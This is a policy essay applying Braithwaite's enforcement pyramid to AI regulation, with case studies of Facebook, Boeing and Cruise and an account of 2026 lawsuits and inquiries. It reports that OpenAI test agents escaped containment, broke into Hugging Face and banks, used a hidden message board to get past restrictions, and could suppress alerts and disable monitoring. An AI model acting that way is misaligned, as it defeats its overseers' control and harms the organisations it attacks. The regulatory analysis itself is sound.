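They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid, with the mildest and most common at the bottom. The levels below follow Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, where he warned that different industries need different levels. The AI examples are illustrations.

| Rung, from the bottom up | What it might mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | After test agents escape for the first time, the regulator asks for the root cause and agrees a dated repair plan |
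| Warning letter | The developer misses a date, and the regulator names the broken promise and the penalty that comes next |
| Civil penalty | The developer pays a fine for each day it runs agents without the monitoring it promised |
| Criminal penalty | Prosecutors charge the company with knowingly giving investigators false test results |
| Suspension | The developer must stop one activity, such as testing agents with internet access, until outsiders have checked the repair |
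| Revocation | The developer permanently loses permission to offer the product |

Most governments do not license AI developers, so the top two rungs would often need a court order or a new law.

Most cases should end near the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, partly because persuasion takes less time and money than punishment. Braithwaite remarks that mine inspectors who punish every breach will spend more time in court than in mines. Heavy punishment also leads companies to fight their regulator and look for loopholes, and it alienates managers who would have complied anyway. Braithwaite adds that regulators have to rely on persuasion in industries where technology changes faster than the rules, as it does in AI.

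Persuasion works on less willing companies only if a harsher response may follow. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if they believed the government would punish the 5%.

The theory borrows from a repeated game in which a regulator and a company both do best by cooperating, but the company gains by cheating if the regulator doesn't respond. A good strategy in many such games is tit for tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, then retaliating, and forgiving as soon as it cooperates again. The pyramid adds a range of penalties, from mild to severe. A regulator whose only penalty is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows this. The threat of the most severe penalty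 is therefore credible only if the regulator also has milder ones it can actually use.

The evidence for this approach is suggestive. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, one group had enormous powers, such as the power to shut down oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. That fits the theory, but Braithwaite admits that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others. An agency may also leave its powers unused because it has grown too close to the industry. *Responsive regulation*, on Braithwaite's website, lists later studies in support, including a 2016 systematic review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, which found that combinations of measures deterred corporate crime more reliably than single ones. This supports having several kinds of response, but it doesn't test whether regulators should escalate through them in order.

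A company may also fail because it doesn't know how to comply. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (Braithwaite, 2005) gives the example of a nuclear plant manager who lacks the engineering knowledge for the job. A friendly talk or a fine won't teach the manager engineering, so the regulator has to remove the manager or, if the whole company is incapable, revoke its licence. An AI developer may say that nobody yet knows how to stop agents from breaking out. If that is true, fines will achieve little, and the regulator has a stronger case for limiting what the agents may do.

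### When to step up, and when to step down

Four events justify moving up the pyramid.

The first reason to stop accepting explanations is a broken commitment. If a regulator held back because of a company's promise, it can reconsider when the company breaks that promise, even if nobody was hurt. In May 2025, xAI promised to stop unreviewed changes to Grok's prompt. In July, retired instructions reached the prompt. A regulator that had accepted the May promise could reasonably have replaced it with a binding order and a fine for the next breach.

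In the second case, the company has withheld a fact. The regulator has to establish that the company knew the fact and that it mattered. If both are true, the regulator should stop relying on the company's summaries and demand the records behind them.

If a failure recurs with the same root cause, the accepted repair did not work, and the next one needs an outside test before the regulator accepts it. A failure with a different cause can start again near the lowest level of escalation, although a company that keeps producing new kinds of failure may have a wider problem with how it approves changes.

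The fourth is a refusal to hand over records, which the regulator needs to judge the other three. Companies are entitled to challenge an excessive demand in court, as OpenAI is doing in British Columbia, and a good-faith challenge should not count as a refusal. The regulator can ask for a quick ruling and an order to preserve the records in the meantime. A company that deletes records or ignores a deadline it hasn't contested deserves a much harsher response.

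This list omits press outrage and a rising number of reported incidents. The number may be rising only because the company has started looking for them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfect safety policies would not prevent every serious failure.

A regulator should ease a sanction and return to persuasion once the company has handed over the records, fixed the fault and passed an outside retest. The system should also have been in normal use for a period without the failure recurring, under monitoring good enough to have caught it. If the regulator states these conditions when it imposes the sanction, the company knows what to work towards, and the regulator can't quietly drop them under pressure. Returning to persuasion is still difficult, as Baldwin and Black note, because punishment damages the trust that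 persuasion depends on.

Regulators can also be too easily persuaded. In the 1980s, the chairman of Australia's consumer regulator, a former tobacco company director, privately negotiated the text of an advertisement meant to correct the industry's misleading claims about passive smoking. A consumer group challenged it, and a federal court found the correction misleading too. Braithwaite, a commissioner who objected to the deal, tells this story in *Responsive Excellence* (2015). He and Ayres wanted public interest groups to take part in enforcement for this reason. A regulator of AI could publish the promises it accepts from developers and ask the organisations that AI agents attacked whether those promises cover what happened to them.

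### When to skip rungs

A regulator that moves up the enforcement pyramid one level at a time gives a company several chances to fail again. Baldwin and Black argue that this may be unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic, and that the regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels. Braithwaite prefers to start with dialogue, even at a nuclear plant that has broken safety rules, unless there are compelling reasons not to. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, in *Regulatory Approaches, Models and Tools*, tells officials not to treat the pyramid as a rigid sequence and to start higher when there is a risk of harm.

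Braithwaite allows exceptions, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In practice, the decision should depend on how much could go wrong while the regulator escalates. Suppose an activity has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and the regulator needs a year to move from a first meeting to a suspension. The chance of a catastrophe during that year is about 11% (1 − 0.99^12). If a two-week halt would cost the company a few million dollars, the regulator should order it on the first day and hold talks during the halt.

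Nobody can measure that monthly risk for an AI system, and a regulator that treats every incident as a potential catastrophe will shut down a lot of harmless work. Emergency halts should therefore be narrow, and they should expire quickly unless the regulator can justify them to a court. A halt might be justified for an agent that escapes its sandbox and can attack hospitals, but not for a chatbot that flatters its users.

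### Facebook: a promise, then $5 billion

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, charged Facebook with telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing it to become public. The settlement that the FTC (2012) finalized on August 10, 2012 required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing information beyond their privacy settings, but Facebook paid nothing. Orrick's *FTC Finalizes Privacy Settlement with Facebook* (2012) reports that outsiders would assess Facebook's privacy practices for 20 years, and that one commissioner objected because the agreement let Facebook deny the charges. Future violations could cost Facebook up to $16,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC approves settlement with Facebook on user privacy*.

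This was close to the bottom of the pyramid, and it came with the threat of a penalty, though it was hard to tell what that threat meant in practice. In 2018, journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. At $16,000 for each user, the maximum penalty would have been about $1.4 trillion, which no government would try to collect. The assessors had not warned of a problem, and the accounting firm PwC had judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017.

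On July 24, 2019, nearly seven years after the order, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges of violating it, according to the FTC (2019). That was nearly 20 times the previous record penalty for privacy or data security (Hunton, *FTC Announces Record Breaking Facebook Settlement Order*, 2019), but only about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it did not change the company's business model.

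The accompanying restrictions probably mattered more than the money. They created an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and required a privacy review of every new or changed product. The new assessor also proved more useful. In May 2023, the FTC said the assessor had found several "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme, according to Courthouse News. The agency proposed to stop the company, by then called Meta, from profiting from minors' data. It also proposed to block new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme complied. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* criticised this condition for giving the assessor control of every launch.

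Meta said it was exceeding its obligations and that the current assessment had already taken more than 200,000 hours, according to The Dallas Express. Commissioner Bedoya supported starting the process, but in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023) he questioned whether the alleged violations were connected closely enough to the proposed ban on using minors' data. His doubt is a useful check on escalation, because a tougher remedy should still address what went wrong.

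The process then slowed down. The FTC rejected several of Meta's legal arguments in January 2025 (Ferguson, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). In June 2025, a judge paused Meta's constitutional challenge to wait for other courts (Law360, *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission et al*). More than two years after proposing the stricter order, the FTC had not been able to impose it. AI models change within months, so a regulator that took this long would be correcting a product that no longer existed.

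### Boeing: a breach without a trial

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Prosecutors accused Boeing of deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software involved in both crashes. On January 7, 2021, Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the Justice Department filed a charge but agreed to drop it if the company kept its promises for three years.

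Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, while $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. Boeing also promised to improve its fraud-prevention programme and reported on its own progress without an independent monitor.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the end of Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May, the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to put an adequate anti-fraud programme into practice. The department did not formally base this finding on the blowout. Boeing said it had honoured the agreement.

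The department had reserved the right to prosecute, and at first it escalated. In July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor. But in December, a federal judge rejected the deal, objecting to how the parties would choose the monitor and to the court's limited role in supervising it. In May 2025, the department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million more for the families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality, and would hire a consultant instead of accepting a monitor. The judge dismissed the case that November, although he said the agreement did not secure the accountability needed for public safety.

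The agreements got the families money and made Boeing spend more on compliance, but they produced no conviction. After a formal finding of breach, Boeing ended up with lighter supervision than the plea would have imposed. Another large company could reasonably conclude that prosecutors would rather renegotiate than go to trial.

The FAA had a more usable sanction. After the blowout, it temporarily grounded similar aircraft, then limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX jets a month until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality controls. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The cap restricted the activity that had gone wrong, cost Boeing money for as long as the problem lasted, and gave the FAA a simple way to ease the sanction gradually. An AI regulator could do the same by limiting how many agents a developer may run at once and raising the limit as containment improves.

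### Cruise: three weeks to a suspension

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV says the video it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly, and that Cruise employees who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. The firm blamed poor judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and found no proof of a deliberate plan to deceive.

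On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The DMV had gone from a first meeting to nearly the top of the enforcement pyramid in three weeks. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, which made the suspension easier to impose quickly than a complete shutdown.

Cruise took its cars off the road and changed their software, and its chief executive resigned in November. The fines came later and were minor compared with these consequences. California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500, the federal road safety agency fined it $1.5 million, and the Justice Department fined it $500,000 after Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.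 GM cited the cost and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only cause, but the suspension had left Cruise far behind its rivals.

Of the three regulators, the DMV changed the company's behavior most quickly. It controlled a permit, so Cruise had to persuade the DMV before resuming operations. The FTC and the Justice Department had to build a case while the company carried on.

### Does punishment teach companies to hide failures?

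The main objection to escalation is that a company could also learn from the Cruise case to tell regulators as little as possible and hide the rest.

Braithwaite describes how Australian insurers sold worthless policies in 22 remote Aboriginal communities in the early 1990s. He first argued for prosecution, but the regulator instead made executives meet their victims. One insurer then investigated itself, compensated 2,000 customers and dismissed 80 employees and agents. The publicity helped a police union discover that a second insurer had misled its members, in a case with 300,000 victims. Braithwaite now thinks a prosecution might have collapsed and uncovered much less. He is judging his own theory, and nobody can know how a trial would have gone, but the example shows that a company negotiating a remedy can reveal more than it would as a defendant.

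A simple condition describes when a company that cares only about cost will disclose an incident:

D < q × H

D is the total cost to the company if it discloses the incident, including fines, lawsuits and lost customers. H is the total cost if someone catches it hiding the incident, and q is the chance of getting caught. When deciding whether to disclose, the company compares D, which is certain, with H, which is larger but which it pays only if caught.

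If H is $100 million and q is 0.2, hiding has an expected cost of $20 million, so the company discloses only if D is below that. If q rises to 0.5, the company discloses as long as D is below $50 million.

Suppose disclosure would cost $30 million, half of it a fine and half lawsuits and lost business. With q at 0.2, the company stays silent. A regulator can change this in three ways:

- waive the fine, which cuts D to $15 million;
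- raise the penalty for concealment, so that H exceeds $150 million;
- improve detection, so that q exceeds 0.3.

Punishment therefore encourages hiding only if it is about as heavy for developers who report failures as for those who conceal them. If lawsuits and lost business alone came to $25 million, even waiving the whole fine would not be enough to encourage reporting, and the regulator would have to improve detection or raise the penalty for concealment.

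The condition leaves out shame, loyalty and the wish to protect people, which lead some companies to disclose incidents even when disclosure isn't in their interest. It also applies only to incidents the company knows about. A company can avoid deciding whether to disclose by not looking for incidents, so a regulator that offers leniency also has to require monitoring.

### What aviation forgives

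American aviation made it easier to report safety problems after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

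Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent reports to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

The immunity is limited. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

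- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

A pilot can't use the system to excuse recklessness or escape the consequences of a crash. The FAA can still act on evidence it obtains elsewhere, such as radar data.

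These limits reflect what safety specialists call a just culture, an idea associated with the psychologist James Reason. An organisation with a just culture punishes people who knowingly take an unreasonable risk, but not people who make honest mistakes. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a colleague with the same training and information might have done the same thing. If so, punishing the individual will not prevent a repeat.

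To apply this test to OpenAI, a regulator would ask what other trained staff would have done with the June alert about its agents. If most would have let the agents' test continue, the fault lies mainly in the company's rules and training. If someone ignored a clear instruction to stop it, that person is more to blame. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has warned that the result depends heavily on who decides what counts as error and what counts as recklessness. A company that decides this alone may call its managers' decisions honest mistakes and a junior engineer's decisions reckless.

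People report more when it is safe to do so. NASA's system has received more than two million reports. After Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting in 2001, reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Incidents themselves are very unlikely to have increased that much, so most of the rise must have come from incidents that controllers would previously have kept to themselves. It is harder to show that the reports prevented crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

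### Would it work for AI companies?

NASA's system protects individuals, whereas an AI regulator would mainly deal with companies. The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for airlines and manufacturers is a closer model. A company can avoid a fine if it reports a violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a fix that the FAA checks. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends piloting a similar safe harbour for AI developers.

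Anonymity would be much harder to preserve. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so the details of an unusual break-out may identify the developer. If the regulator removes enough detail to protect the company, other developers may not learn how to prevent the same failure. Competitors also have an incentive to use one another's reports in their marketing.

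Pilots also have stronger reasons to be honest. They share the danger with their passengers, and they know that radar or a flight recorder may expose a mistake. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation, the developer's staff are seldom in danger, and the best evidence is on the developer's own servers. In the disclosure condition, aviation combined a low D with a high q. An AI regulator that offered immunity without gaining access to logs would get the low D without the high q.

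Immunity should lapse when a failure recurs from a cause that the company promised to remove, or the promise would mean nothing. But this makes it more expensive to disclose the failures that the regulator most needs to hear about. If disclosing a repeat costs $40 million and H is still $100 million, the company will report it only if the chance of discovery is above 40%. To raise that chance, the regulator needs better access to the company's logs after a broken promise than it had before, and it should make that access part of the first step up.

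## What have regulators and courts done so far?

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and their other break-ins. Reuters reports that this is the first state lawsuit over these attacks. British and European regulators have been investigating X over Grok since January. No court or regulator has yet decided whether either company broke the law in these cases.

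### California v. OpenAI

California first formally warned OpenAI in September 2025, when Attorney General Rob Bonta and his Delaware counterpart wrote to the company about ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users. Bonta wanted a rapid response but left the choice of remedy to OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

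The Hugging Face attack led to tougher demands. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that asked OpenAI for answers in August (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation the same month. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued about seven weeks later.

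The first of the state's two legal claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but removed safeguards during experiments and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, not that they caused the attack.

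The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Polluting a river is a traditional example. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK. Florida had already made the same claim against OpenAI in a June lawsuit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land (2026).

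Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. A California court ordered three companies to pay for removing lead paint from homes, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, a California judge rejected nuisance claims against opioid manufacturers. The state's position against OpenAI is stronger in one respect, because it objects to the company's own conduct rather than how customers used a product. But nobody has shown that the break-ins did widespread damage, so the state may have to rely on the risk of future harm.

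Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI has called it unprecedented. OpenAI's own timeline helps the state, since its staff saw warning signs in May and June. The state also cites OpenAI's alleged admission of more than 80 losses of control to show that the attack was not an isolated event. When staff noticed these incidents matters more than the total. OpenAI had plenty of warning if staff noticed 50 of them before July, but if they found most of them later by searching old records, the incidents are better evidence of poor monitoring than of ignored warnings.

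One allegation in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* conflicts with OpenAI's account. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but according to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on its own systems revealed it. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether OpenAI's monitoring worked late or not at all.

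### The dispute over records

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about.

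The state had good reason to escalate if OpenAI simply refused to hand over records, but the company may have raised legal objections or still been searching. OpenAI expected its review of its agents' records to take months, and the state sued after seven weeks. They may also have disagreed about what the state was entitled to. After OpenAI received the subpoena, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri promised information about "the incident", according to IBTimes UK, while the state wanted details of every incident.

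The lawsuit could produce the records even if the state loses. During pre-trial discovery, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The state could ask who let the agents' test continue after the June alert.

### What California wants

California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return any money it gained through unfair competition. It seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

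The size of the penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

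The court order is likely to matter more than the money because it would address the testing itself and replace OpenAI's voluntary promises with duties a judge could enforce.

Pusateri objected that the state had singled out OpenAI for an industry-wide problem. He told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, including publishing reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for disclosing incidents. He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Some of these steps could reduce the need for a court order, but they don't address the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

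The state has not yet proved its allegations. It makes them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that it thinks they are true but does not yet claim firsthand knowledge. California normally gives defendants 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due until mid-December at the earliest. Bonta promoted the suit again in his newsletter on November 22, but Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no new filing.

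California also has a financial reason to be lenient. It attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In budget projections, this money helps turn the state's deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, which makes it harder to argue that the state is too dependent on the industry to act.

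### Why the reporting law did not apply

California already had a law about serious AI incidents, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its 15-day and 24-hour reporting deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", of which it defines four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
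- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. That seems to follow from the definition, because although OpenAI lost control of its models, nobody died or was injured. The attack also fell far short of SB 53's catastrophe level of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

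The fourth category fits best, because it is the only one that doesn't require harm. The agents used a hidden message board and got past OpenAI's restrictions. But the category requires deception, and exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deceptive. It also requires evidence that the agents' conduct raised the risk of a catastrophe. In October, OpenAI reported that its internal agents could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, which comes closer to meeting the definition if any of them did so outside a test.

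A lower threshold would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI announced its role one day after discovering it. The threshold matters more for incidents that no outsider has noticed. OpenAI took from May to September to publish the exposed-credentials case. A 15-day deadline for all unauthorised access would have required OpenAI to report that case to the state by June 9.

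The public might still have learned little, because the text passed by the California Legislature bars the Office of Emergency Services from including trade secrets, or details that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, in its required reports to lawmakers and the governor.

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The attorney general can seek the same penalty if a large developer makes materially false statements about its compliance. But Bonta based his lawsuit on older laws, which allow a court to impose penalties and order changes to OpenAI's testing.

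California considered a broader rule before SB 53. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, now calls the choice of a narrower law a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). He has an interest in defending his bill, but the incidents of 2026 support his criticism of SB 53's threshold.

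OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 strengthened. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI proposed mandatory monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description, but monitoring is useful to the state only if developers must also report what they find. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on the government to verify them, and the government can't do that if companies may withhold the most informative failures.

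### Ofcom's two cases against X

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026, days after Grok's sexualised images caused an outcry. The investigation covers how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided what to remove. By October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the Online Safety Act, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it will issue a provisional finding, hear X's response and then make a final decision.

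Ofcom's investigation found that people could view pornography through some X accounts without proving they were adults. X fixed this, so Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation but continues to monitor the age checks.

Ofcom had less power over the separate Grok app and website because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots, so Ofcom could not investigate whether people had used them to create illegal images. Even so, after talks with Ofcom, the company restricted images of real people in revealing clothes, and later blocked British users from creating or viewing pornography with Grok's image tools.

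Persuasion therefore achieved something Ofcom could not have ordered, though how much is less clear. Reuters reporters, some in Britain, could still get sexualised images of real people from Grok in late January. Ofcom says it will monitor the restrictions but has published no test results for them. The pornography block also depends on a user's internet address, which people can disguise.

Ofcom's other case concerns terrorist content and illegal hate speech on X, not Grok. In May, X promised that over each three-month period it would:

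- review reports of such content within 24 hours on average;
- review at least 85% of them within 48 hours.

X must send Ofcom data every quarter for a year. The first report showed that X had met both targets and had apparently become faster. Ofcom is comparing X's figures with its own tests, which is a better check than relying on the company's figures alone.

The targets measure how quickly X reviews a report, not whether it makes the right decision, so X could meet them by promptly rejecting every complaint. It could also meet them while some people waited a long time. If X reviewed 90% of reports in one hour and the rest in nine days, the average would still be only 22.5 hours. Ofcom appears to recognise part of this problem, since it remains concerned about whether X removes illegal posts. A regulator that accepts a promise from an AI developer should measure harm as well as speed.

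### The European Commission and Grok

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened its own case against X over Grok under the Digital Services Act (DSA). This law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok and whether it limited the spread of illegal images.

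None of X's three annual risk reports mentions or assesses Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates the risk of its spread as low because X considered its controls adequate.

Vergnolle, a legal scholar, examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. X might argue that Grok is a separate service run by a different company. Vergnolle's argument is strong for the version of Grok that answers posts on X, and weaker for the separate app. The first report is easier to excuse than the other two because it was due in 2023, before xAI released Grok. Vergnolle summarised her findings in an opinion article ahead of the full study, and the Commission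 does not have to accept her interpretation.

By early December, more than ten months after opening the case, the Commission had not reached a decision. That is not unusually slow, since its first decision against X took almost two years. That decision, in December 2025, fined X €120 million over paid "verified" badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster, blocking Grok within days of the scandal in January. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. A temporary block can stop harm quickly, but it does not establish whether X should have foreseen the risk, which the Commission's case could do.

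### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU AI Act gives the Commission separate powers over general-purpose models, the kind that run products such as ChatGPT and Grok. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

Developers of these models must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than SB 53's because property damage well below $1 billion can qualify, but a break-in that does no lasting damage might not.

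The voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines for developers that have signed it. They promise a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for supplying misleading information or refusing access, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

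These powers may not cover every failure in testing. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The Commission could argue that a developer's duty to manage risks applies throughout a model's life, including its development, and a court may eventually have to decide.

The Commission has made little visible use of its new powers. It does not seem to have publicly restricted a model or fined a developer under them. It has received OpenAI's report about the German wiki, but that does not show that the Commission has acted on it.

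### Other inquiries and pending bills

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, an official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. The agency can demand documents and testimony and act against unfair or deceptive practices. It has not announced any charges in this inquiry. A year earlier, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children.

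On November 18, Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes confirmed that her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that had allegedly broken into banks' networks, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha (2026). Her staff have been collecting access logs from banks, but she would not name the banks or the other companies. She has not decided whether to bring charges.

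A prosecutor usually has to prove a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness, and an agent's intentions don't automatically count as its developer's. Arizona would therefore need evidence of what people at the company knew. Earlier failures could provide it, because a company that has seen its agents escape before can't easily claim it was unaware of the risk.

In Australia, where one of OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal in June, parliament held a hearing on October 6. Australian parliamentary committees can call witnesses and recommend new laws, but they can't fine a company for a security failure and have little practical power over executives who live abroad. They are still forums in Bovens's sense, because their members can ask follow-up questions in public.

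The US Congress was still debating new rules in November. Reuters reports that one proposal would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Two older Senate bills deal more directly with penalties and liability. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, which would undercut OpenAI's argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases that ChatGPT is a service. Neither has become law, and any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse. The developers have also signed a White House agreement on responsible AI, which NPR notes is nonbinding.

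### Does repetition increase the penalty?

Several of these laws take repetition into account. The DSA does so most directly, by requiring the Commission to consider the "recurrence" of an infringement when it sets a fine. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a judge can consider the number of violations and how persistent the misconduct was. If OpenAI disobeyed a court order, the maximum penalty would rise from $2,500 to $6,000 per violation, and each day could count as a separate violation. Under Ofcom's penalty guidelines, repeated breaches may lead to significantly higher fines.

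The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but if the company then breaks the order resulting from that case, it can owe more than $50,000 per violation. This is why the FTC fined Facebook only after the company had broken its 2012 order.

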